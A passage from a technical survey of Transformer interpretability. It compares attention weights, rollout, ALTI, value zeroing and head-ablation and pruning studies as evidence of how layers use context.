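$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(a_a\,\|\,a_b)$$

where the subscripts $a$ and $b$ mark the adversary and the original model. TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL is a measure of how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Such models do exist. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905 and predictions that differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, with an average divergence in weights of 0.615 out of 0.69. So a single trained model can reach the same verdicts with very different weights, as Jain and Wallace had supposed.

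But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave that adversary's weights to the simple network, its F1 was 0.700, far below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights. On the film-review sentences the scores were 0.592 and 0.812. The anemia notes were an exception, with no loss.

These results are consistent with each other if the adversary's recurrent encoder moves the information that determines the prediction to whichever positions its attention favours. The attention weights would then correctly describe where the attention step reads, but, as in the relay problem, the words at those positions need not be the ones that mattered.

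Later papers questioned what the trained adversary can show. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary trained to match every prediction, including the mistakes, will tend to rely on the same patterns in the data as the original model and so learn similar attention weights. If so, the test understates how freely the weights can vary. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the procedure did not produce different weights when repeated on question answering and sentence inference. The evidence that a whole model can learn misleading weights therefore comes from text classification.

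### Faithful and plausible explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's computation depends on what someone wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation convinces people but need not be faithful to the computation. Attention maps can still be plausible explanations given their results and Jain and Wallace's, but those results give researchers reason to doubt that a map is the only faithful explanation.

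Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do harm. A judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending may be worse off than one who sees none. They also warned against testing faithfulness by whether explanations help users. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

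They identified three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another.

The first assumption is hard to defend for the trained adversary. If its encoder does move information to different positions, it reaches the same predictions through a different computation, and a faithful account of that computation should also differ. The adversary is therefore good evidence against treating attention weights as measures of word importance, but only weak evidence that they fail to record which positions the attention step reads from.

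The third assumption, that tokens contribute independently, matters more for claims about integration. Erasure tests and heat maps both rely on it. A heat map gives each token its own number, but if a layer combines two tokens so that the effect of one depends on the other, separate numbers can't represent that dependence. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption without endorsing it.

They also thought that because any explanation simplifies the model, someone will always find a case where it fails, so it was a mistake to ask simply whether a method is faithful. They proposed asking how faithful it is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Serrano and Smith's encoder comparison already gives an answer of that kind.

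### Rollout: following information down to the words

A Transformer's first layer resembles a classifier with no encoder, because each vector it attends to still represents one token. From the second layer on, each vector mixes information from several tokens. If this mixing breaks the link between attention weights and words, the link should hold in the first layer and weaken in later ones.

Abnar and Zuidema found this in a small six-layer Transformer without a causal mask. They trained it to read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96 percent of the time. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation, over 2,000 sentences, between this importance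 and the attention each token receives from the token used for classification.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Attention rollout is the method of multiplying attention tables described earlier. If $W^l$ is the table of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the table in which each token attends only to itself, then

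$$R^{l}=A^{l}A^{l-1}\cdots A^{1},\qquad A^{l}=\tfrac12 W^{l}+\tfrac12 I$$

Attention flow instead treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from an input word to a token in a later layer. The earlier route from "Beats" to "by", with halved weights of 0.25 and 0.30, counted as 0.075 in rollout. In attention flow, it can carry 0.25, the capacity of its narrowest pipe.

Both methods account for relays, and both do far better than raw weights above the first layer. We would expect this if the late layers read from positions that already contain information from other words. However, the correlations varied a lot from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations between about 0.2 and 0.5. The advantage also nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on a sentiment task, where the last layer's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights,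 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises these tests for measuring importance using only the model under study, with no outside benchmark. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard this is a strength, because a benchmark of the words that people consider important would test plausibility, and a model may get the right answer from other words.

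Rollout's more serious problem is that it leaves out parts of the computation, including the value vectors, normalisation and the MLPs. It also favours early tokens in a model with a causal mask, because more tokens can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before applying either method to such a model.

### Weighting by the value vector

Kobayashi and colleagues corrected a different omission with the measure introduced earlier, the length of each token's weighted vector:

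$$\lVert a_{ij}\,v_jW_O\rVert$$

Besides separator tokens, they examined common words in BERT. The vectors $v_jW_O$ were shorter for more frequent words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and its vector's length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT thus reduces the contribution of words such as "the" through the value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

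They also tested the corrected score on a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word with the highest-scoring German word and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. The alignment error rate is 0 for a perfect match. In the best layer, the second, it was 29.8 percent with raw weights and 25.0 percent with the corrected score. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4 percent.

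The comparison also shows that early layers attended to the source of the word the model had just received, and later layers to the source of the next word. After the English word "a", for example, early layers attended to the German "ein" and later layers to "Schüler", the source of "student". Attention in the second layer best matched the human alignments for the word just received, and attention in the fifth best matched those for the next word. Averaged over all layers, the error was above 60 percent even with the corrected score, so most layers' attention matched the human alignments poorly.

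The translation test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it rewards agreement with human alignments. A translation model could relay information between tokens in ways that match no human alignment. The score needs no validation as a description of what each token adds to a head's output, because it follows from the head's formula.

### ALTI: the whole attention step

The attention sublayer adds the heads' output to the token's own stream, and BERT then normalises the sum. A later method by Kobayashi's group, on which *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* builds, divides the result of all this among the tokens. Normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and rescales each entry. If we hold $\sigma_i$ at its actual value, everything except a constant is a linear map $L$, and the output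 $y_i$ becomes a sum with one vector per token:

$$y_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+\text{const},\qquad T_i(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,L\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij}v^h_jW^h_O+[\,j=i\,]\,x_i\Big)$$

The bracket $[\,j=i\,]$ is 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others, so a token's own stream counts as its own contribution. This replaces the fixed half share that rollout assigns to the stream with the actual amount. The earlier work found that in BERT the stream outweighs what attention adds, and that the tokens mix less than the attention maps suggest.

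Kobayashi's group scored each token by the length of $T_i(x_j)$. ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, scores it by how close $T_i(x_j)$ comes to the final sum:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

The subscript 1 means that distances are sums of absolute differences. Ordinary length squares the coordinates, so the few that have huge values in these models would dominate the score. ALTI then multiplies the tables of $c_{ij}$ across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

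Suppose three tokens contribute $(4,0)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(1,2)$, which add up to $(2,2)$. If credit is proportional to vector length, the first token gets 43 percent and the third gets 24 percent. But the first two vectors mostly cancel. ALTI gives those two tokens zero and the third all the credit, because only the third vector is close to the sum. ALTI accounts for cancellation, but a token that scores zero can still affect the sum, which would be $(-2,2)$ without the first token.

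The validation used BERT and two variants, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on three sets of reviews, and BERT alone on subject–verb agreement. One test deleted the tokens that a method ranked highest, from 5 to 50 percent of the text, and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A second test kept only those tokens. ALTI did better than rollout and all the gradient methods in every case, by a little on short sentences and by more on long reviews.

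This is good evidence about which input words a model relies on, but weaker evidence about any one layer, because the test evaluates the product of all the layers' tables. Deleting half of a review also produces text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the test assumes that tokens contribute independently.

### Value zeroing: adding the MLP

None of these measures includes the MLP, which processes the mixed vector in the same layer. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, included it by changing the model instead of decomposing it. To find out how much token $i$ depends on token $j$ in a given layer, they replace $v_j$ with zeros in all of the layer's heads and compute the layer's output for token $i$ again, through the MLP and both normalisations. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original one:

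$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\right)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the original output of the layer and $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ the output without token $j$'s value.

Value zeroing leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, whereas attention knockout rescales the remaining weights. In the earlier three-token example, knocking out the first token moved the output from 0.67 to 2.00. Zeroing its value instead gives 0.60, which removes only the 0.07 that the token contributed.

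| Measure | Value vectors | Residual stream | Normalisation | MLP | Relays through earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | no | no | no | no | no |
| Attention rollout | no | fixed at one half | no | no | yes |
| Length of weighted value | yes | no | no | no | no |
| ALTI | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Value zeroing, one layer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the measures on sentences in which a single word decides the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT filled such blanks correctly 96 percent of the time, so it must use the deciding word somewhere. For each layer, the researchers checked how much of each measure's score for the blank went to that word.

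Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, and weighting them by the value vectors helped clearly. Adding the residual stream and the normalisation after the attention sublayer made BERT seem to hardly use the deciding word. Value zeroing, which also includes the MLP, reversed this result and did best in every layer. ALTI's scores for single layers, before they are multiplied across layers, were poor. Including more of the model's components can therefore make the scores less accurate if others are left out.

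The test rewards a measure for finding the deciding word in every layer, but a model may not need to read that word in every layer. One layer could bring in the fact that "pictures" is plural, and the residual stream would carry it through the later layers. A measure that correctly showed no further reading in those layers would then score badly. Mohebbi and colleagues also trained classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from each layer's vectors. The probes did better in layers where value zeroing gave the relevant word a higher score. This is a better test of single layers, although a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

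### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments have compared attention with behaviour or with the effect of removing a head. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. It averages attention over heads and layers at the step where the model chooses the word, then compares failures with successes. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, attention to the instruction was nearly the same in both. The forbidden word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in each. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal and warns against treating them as a direct measure of what a model uses.

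*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares, in 36 matched cases, five kinds of message inserted while a model was generating text. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. The only kind that had an effect received less attention, about the same amount as another kind that had no effect. The ranking by attention followed how surprising the words were.

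Both experiments average attention over heads, so they could miss a single head whose attention made the difference. The second also covers only one layer. The experiments show that average attention predicts behaviour poorly, but they don't establish whether a particular head's attention predicts it well.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues studied individual heads in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026). TabPFN-2.5 is a Transformer for tables that receives rows with known answers and predicts the answer for a new row in a single pass. The version they used has 18 layers, and in each layer three heads let a row's columns exchange information. They tested it on two artificial problems, one where the answer was $a\cdot b+c$ and one where it was the square of the sum of 50 columns.

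In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 were almost equally selective. Their attention entropy, scaled so that an even split gives 1, was 0.22 for both heads on the first problem, and 0.22 for head 0 and 0.24 for head 2 on the second. But removing head 2 changed the first problem's predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing either of the other heads from any layer. Removing head 0 from layer 0 had almost no effect on either problem.

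Diffuse attention did not mean that a head had no effect on the prediction, either. Gupta and colleagues disturbed the inputs, then restored one head's undisturbed output and measured how far the prediction moved back. On the first problem, head 1's entropy never fell below 0.61 in the layers they examined. Restoring that head's output at layer 12 still moved the prediction back by 0.196 standard deviations, close to head 2's best result of 0.228 at layer 6.

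Head 2's attention was also most selective at layer 6 on both problems, but removing it had the largest effect at layer 0 on the first problem and layer 16 on the second. Choosing the layer where attention was most selective would therefore have missed the head's most important layer on both problems.

The result has limits. Entropy does not measure where attention goes, so heads 0 and 2 may have attended to different tokens. Comparing their full maps, or the lengths of their weighted values, might have distinguished them. Head 0 could also do work that other heads make up for when it is removed. The first problem is tiny, with only four tokens per row by the paper's own formula, and even the largest removal effect is modest. Two artificial problems in a model of tables are weak evidence of how common such a result is in language models, but they show that it can happen, so selectivity does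 not prove that a head is necessary.

### From weights to what a layer does

Attention weights support some narrow inferences about layers. Combined with the value vectors, they describe exactly what each position adds to a head's output in a given run, at any depth of any Transformer. For example, we can use them to show that a head in layer 9 takes most of its output from positions more than 100 tokens back.

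Researchers can safely treat attention to a position as attention to the word at that position only in the first layer. In later layers, they need rollout, ALTI or a similar method to relate positions to words, and the resulting estimates depend on the method's assumptions. Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders suggests that the risk of error grows as more information is mixed across positions, so it should be greatest in the late layers, where claims about global integration are most common.

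High attention is also weak evidence of importance. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers, the item with the most attention usually mattered more than a random one, so weights are a reasonable way to choose what to test first. Similar weights can also accompany different computations. The averages in *Semantic Gravity Wells* are nearly identical, but the model could still have processed the instruction differently in the two cases, through the value vectors or the MLPs.

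Establishing that a layer combines information from two tokens requires varying both, as the earlier example of two bits showed. No score for single tokens can therefore establish it, however much of the layer the score includes.

Value zeroing scores also don't show that the model's final output depends on the information a layer brings in. They measure the change in one layer's output, and later layers may cancel that change or not use it. To test whether the final output depends on a head or layer, researchers have to remove it and observe the result.

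## Removing attention heads

When a researcher removes a head to test whether the model depends on it, the later layers still need a vector in place of that head's output. The researcher has to choose that vector and decide whether to let the outputs of later heads change as a result. A head can appear vital under one set of choices and useless under another.

### What to put in the head's place

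Researchers can replace a head's output with zero, its average output, its output on another text, or a constant optimised to do as little damage as possible. A simplified example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 9 on half of all texts and 11 on the other half. The later layers have learned to subtract 10, which gives the right answer, −1 for the first half and +1 for the second.

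| Replacement | Value supplied | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Average over many texts | 10 | 1 |
| Output on a randomly chosen text | 9 or 11 | 2 |
| Best constant | 10 | 1 |

Zero ablation does a hundred times as much damage as replacing the head's output with its average, because it also removes the constant 10 that the later layers rely on. It measures the effect of removing the head's whole output, including any part that is the same for every text. That part contains no information about the context, so a large effect from zero ablation is not by itself evidence that the head brought any in.

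Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes the part that varies between texts, so it tests whether the model relies on the head's response to this particular text. The result depends on which texts are averaged. If they are all questions whose answer is a person's name, the average may still contain whatever the head contributes on every such question.

Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on another text, which tests what happens when the head responds to the wrong input. In the example, the error is twice that of mean ablation because the later layers use the wrong number half of the time. Resampling is most informative when the two texts differ in one fact, because it then tests whether the head carries that fact.

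An optimised replacement is the constant $r$ that gives the lowest average loss, so any remaining damage comes from losing the head's response to individual texts. In the example, this constant equals the head's average output, but the two can differ when later layers are nonlinear.

Replacing a head's output by any of these methods can put the model in an abnormal internal state. In the example, the head never outputs the average value, 10. A resampled output is realistic by itself, but may conflict with what the other heads contribute about the actual text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that removing a head can shift the inputs of an MLP's neurons and "break" them, even if the head had no meaningful role. An effect that appears only with zero ablation may well be damage of this kind. An effect that persists with averages and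 resampled outputs is better evidence that the model used the head's information.

### Whether later attention may react

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two versions of zero ablation. In a full ablation, they replace a head's output with zeros and let the model recompute everything after it. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and record all its attention weights, then run it again with the head's output set to zero and every attention weight fixed at its recorded value. Removing the head can then change the information that later heads receive, but not their attention weights.

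Suppose head A marks a token that states a fact, and a later head B gives that token 0.9 of its attention if the token is marked and 0.1 if it isn't. If the token's value is 10, with or without the mark, and all other values are 0, fully ablating A reduces B's output from 9 to 1, while a pattern-preserving ablation leaves it at 9. The first-layer head that helps determine where an induction head attends works much like head A, so pattern-preserving ablation would miss its main contribution.

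Holding attention fixed makes the effect of an ablation easier to interpret. In a model without MLPs, a pattern-preserving ablation subtracts exactly the terms of the output scores that pass through the head, apart from a rescaling by normalisation. The effect is not a simple subtraction when the model has MLPs.

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all on small models because of the computation required. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's loss at the 500th token and at the 50th, which shows how much the extra context improves predictions. In small attention-only models, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. For most other heads, removing the head seemed to increase in-context learning, probably because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from repetition in the text.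 If an ablation damages the first kind of prediction, induction heads contribute more, and the difference in loss grows even though the model has got worse.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, also held the other heads' attention fixed while zeroing one head at a time. They wanted to know why models' predictions fit human reading times less well after an early point in training, and suspected specialised heads such as induction heads. In one small model and one set of reading data, removing the heads with the strongest induction behaviour tended to improve the fit. Results for other models, stages of training and datasets were mixed, and they concluded that the decline could not be attributed to specific heads.

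### Early pruning experiments

Two papers from 2019 showed that many heads can be removed from a trained Transformer without much harm to its performance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used zero ablation on BERT and on an English-to-French translation model. The translation model has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, each with six layers of 16 heads for attention within its own text. The decoder has another 96 heads that attend to the source sentence.

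The first experiment removed the 96 encoder heads one at a time. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points.

Next, they removed all heads but the best one from a single layer. In BERT, this never lowered accuracy on an inference task by more than one percentage point. In the translation model, most layers also did well with one head, but leaving only one in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. This attention reads only the source sentence, so the drop shows that the layer was bringing in context that the translation needed. An equal drop from a layer that attends within its own text would be harder to interpret, because its heads may attend mainly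 to the current token.

They then removed heads from the whole model in order of an estimated importance. If $\xi_h$ is a factor that multiplies head $h$'s output, normally 1, the estimate is the average size of the loss's response to a small change in it:

$$I_h=\mathbb E_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value keeps texts on which the head helps from cancelling out those on which it hurts. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

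Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went much further, but let the model adapt. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU points. On film subtitles, keeping four heads was enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model.

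Because the encoder continued to train, the remaining heads could learn to take over the functions of the removed ones. The result therefore shows how few heads the encoder needs after adapting, but doesn't establish how many it used originally. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's parameters fixed so that the decoder could not learn to compensate for the lost heads.

Many of the heads that survived longest attended to the adjacent token or to a grammatically related word, such as a verb's subject. Heads attending to adjacent tokens were also largely the ones that a separate method of tracing contributions rated most important. This matters for the question of global integration because a head can be among the most necessary in the model while reaching only one token away.

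### Redundancy, self-repair and the interaction term

Single removals miss a head's contribution when another head can replace it. Suppose heads A and B both bring the same fact to the final token, and each adds 1 to a sum $s$. A later MLP computes $10\,(s-\max(0,s-1))$, which is 10 whether $s$ is 1 or 2. Removing either head costs nothing, and removing both costs all 10 points. The interaction term measures the discrepancy. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the losses from removing each head alone, and $E_{AB}$ the loss from removing both, then

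$$I_{AB}=E_{AB}-E_A-E_B$$

Here the term is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. A positive term means the heads can substitute for one another, and zero means their effects add up. The term is negative if the model needs both heads at once, for example if the MLP computes $10\max(0,s-1)$. Removing either head then lowers the output by 10, and so does removing both.

In this example B is always active. With self-repair, B contributes the fact only if A has not already done so. The single and joint removals give the same numbers in both cases, but a further run that removes A while holding B's output at its value from the normal run can distinguish them.

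| Relation between the heads | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Remove A, hold B fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both always carry the fact | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B replaces A when A is missing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The model needs both | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

Pattern-preserving ablation is a weaker form of the last test. It stops B from shifting its attention to compensate for the loss of A, but B can still respond to changes in the value vectors. If removing a head has little effect in a full ablation but a much larger effect in a pattern-preserving one, later heads were probably shifting their attention to compensate in the full ablation.

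The interaction term is the same as the earlier test for combination, except that it uses heads instead of tokens and the sign is reversed. A negative term therefore shows that later layers use the two heads' outputs jointly, but both heads may have read the same token.

The interaction between two heads also depends on how the researcher measures performance. Suppose each head adds 3 to the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, and the lead is 5. Removing one head cuts the lead to 2, so the model still answers correctly, but removing both cuts it to −1 and makes the answer wrong. The lead falls by 3 when either head is removed and by 6 when both are, so there is no interaction. Accuracy falls by 0 when either is removed and by 1 when both are, which makes the heads look redundant. It is better to compute the interaction from the answer's score than from the share of correct answers.

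In Michel and colleagues' translation results, the effects of removing heads are far from additive. The changes from removing each of the encoder's 96 heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU points, but removing 80 percent of the heads together lowered the score by about 6 points, to around 30. Noise in the single-head measurements and the coarseness of BLEU may account for some of the gap, but much of it probably arises because the heads can replace one another. The experiment does not show whether the replacements were already active or took over after the removal.

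Olsson and colleagues raise the same possibility for MLPs, that a mechanism may use two attention heads but work reasonably well with one. In-context learning would then depend in a complicated way on which heads are missing, which is one reason they consider their evidence weaker for models with MLPs.

Larger models may have more such backups. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. In the 14-million-parameter model, one head in layer 3 gave an average of 0.76 of its attention to the deciding word. The 410-million-parameter model had more candidates, spread over early and late layers. Removing the chosen heads impaired disambiguation, particularly in the smaller model. Redundancy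 would explain the weaker effect in the larger model, although that model may also use mechanisms that a search for high attention does not find.

The fact that these heads are necessary is not evidence that they use distant context. In the original sentences, the deciding word came directly before the ambiguous one, and the small model's heads were highly sensitive to its position.

### Pruning sink heads

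A head can also be dispensable because it contributes very little. Heads that give most of their attention to a sink are the obvious candidates. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested them in the open models Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They scored each head by the average attention that all tokens give to the first token, then zeroed one head at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

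Removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy almost unchanged in all three models. Removing a head with a low score had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The drops were clearest in Gemma, which has only 272 heads, while the other two models each have more than 1,000. Sok and colleagues suggest that having fewer heads leaves less redundancy. High scores were concentrated in the deeper layers, where removing a head reduced accuracy by close to zero on average. Llama's early layers were an exception, because they had high sink scores but removing a head there occasionally lowered accuracy.

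They then removed the heads with the highest sink scores all at once, leaving the first and last layers intact, and did no further training. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. For comparison, it includes Wanda-SP, a method that chooses what to remove by the size of weights and activations.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Intact | Sink heads removed | Wanda-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
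| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.572 |

The sink score is therefore a good guide to which heads a model can lose, at least on these tests. Llama's average hides considerable damage, however. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Wanda-SP raised perplexity only to 10.75.

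That joint loss may be the sum of many small effects, so it need not be a sign of redundancy. If the pruning ratio counts heads, pruning 25 percent of Llama's 1,024 heads removes 256 of them, and the average loss is 0.05 percentage points of accuracy per head. A test that removes one head at a time could easily miss an effect that small.

A null effect is easier to interpret for these heads than for most, because they add so little to the residual stream that the model could do without them even if no other components compensate. But Sok and colleagues computed the sink scores on MMLU questions too. A head may attend to the sink on these questions because they contain nothing it responds to, but attend to distant tokens in other texts. Sok and colleagues report that high-scoring heads keep attending to the first token as the context grows, which makes this less likely for the most extreme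 heads.

### Retrieval heads and LOCOS

Long texts give a more direct test of whether heads bring in distant information. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a short statement in a long, unrelated text and ask about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified heads that copy the answer from the hidden statement and named them retrieval heads. It found that models further trained for chat or longer contexts use the same retrieval heads as their base models. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads usually make up less than 5 percent of all heads.

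The original method gives a head credit when its most-attended token is in the hidden statement and is also the token that the model produces next. This finds heads that copy tokens, but misses a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the score of "Yuki", a person whom the statement connects with the tower.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score heads by what they add to the answer. Their method, LOCOS, takes the vector $u_y$ that the model uses to compute the score of the correct token $y$, and measures how much each position $j$ contributes to that score through the head:

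$$\phi_j=a_{ij}\,(v_jW_O)\cdot u_y,\qquad S=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j$$

Here $n$ is the length of the hidden statement and $N$ is the length of the whole context. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the statement's length. The head's final score is the average of $S$ over all correct answer tokens. In the paper's illustration, one head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 there and adds 1.3 to that score.

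They tested the method on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the hidden statement may share no words. The contexts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The performance measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the correct answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, on 800 texts that they had not used for choosing the heads:

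| Heads removed | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the same contrast, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by the original retrieval score | 0.292 |
| Random heads, any number up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

Removing the 50 LOCOS heads cut accuracy on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, which requires tracking an object through a story, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. General damage is an unlikely explanation for these drops, because recall of stored facts, such as which country Paris is in, stayed close to normal and simple arithmetic also survived.

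In what Gema and colleagues call mean ablation, they replace a head's query with an average query, rather than replacing the head's output with its average. Where the head attends then no longer depends on the current token, but the head still reads the keys and values and adds its output to the residual stream. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform, although a fixed query can match some keys better than others, including that of a sink. Another part of the paper describes setting the queries to zero, which would make attention exactly uniform. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs these heads to select what they read, but it does not measure the effect of removing their output.

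The researchers chose heads that raise the correct answer's score and then found that the score fell without them, which might seem circular. As a control, they removed the 50 heads with the most negative values of $S$, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the hidden statement, and performance stayed near normal. This control is useful but imperfect, because a head that lowers the answer's score when it attends to the statement also gets a negative $S$.

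Which layers contain the important heads depends on the model. Gema and colleagues report layers only for the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values, not for all 50 removed heads. In Qwen3-8B, these groups are in layers 29 to 34, counting from 0. They are also concentrated in late layers in the two larger Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. But they range from layer 27 to 57 of 64 in OLMo-3.1-32B, and from the first layer to the last in Gemma-3-12B.

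The score is biased towards late layers because it measures only a head's direct contribution to the output. An early head whose information passes through several MLPs before it affects the answer can score close to zero. The researchers checked this in Qwen3-8B by restoring a head's output instead of removing it. They deleted or scrambled the hidden statement, inserted one head's output from the intact text, and measured how much the correct answer recovered. The ten most effective heads were again in late layers (22 to 35), but only two of them were among the top ten by LOCOS. Heads with high original retrieval scores are also spread over a wider range of layers. The researchers warn against concluding that retrieval happens only in late layers.

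These results are strong evidence that Qwen3-8B needs some of its heads to select distant information, but weaker evidence that the same heads synthesise the answer. If "Yuki" comes before "Eiffel Tower" in the hidden statement, earlier layers may already have moved the name into the residual stream at "Tower", and a late head could just copy it from there. The drop on MuSiQue does not show whether these heads synthesise the answer, because a model that cannot retrieve the separate facts cannot combine them either.

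The comparison with attention weights is also less one-sided across the six models than in Qwen3-8B alone. In two of the six, both ways of choosing heads did about equally well. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the top 20 heads by attention weight reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by LOCOS.

### What an effect implies about a layer

If removing heads from a layer has a large effect on a task, the rest of the model could not make up for their contribution. The effect is evidence about context only if the heads were reading other tokens and whatever replaced their output left the later layers in a reasonably normal state. Even then, it does not show how far away those tokens were or whether the layer combined them.

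If removing attention heads has a small effect, those heads add little, on average, to what the rest of the model supplies for the tested texts. A head can still matter a great deal for a few texts. If removing it raises the loss by 2 on one text in a hundred and changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.02. Increases and decreases in loss on different texts can also cancel out, so researchers should look at individual texts as well as the average.

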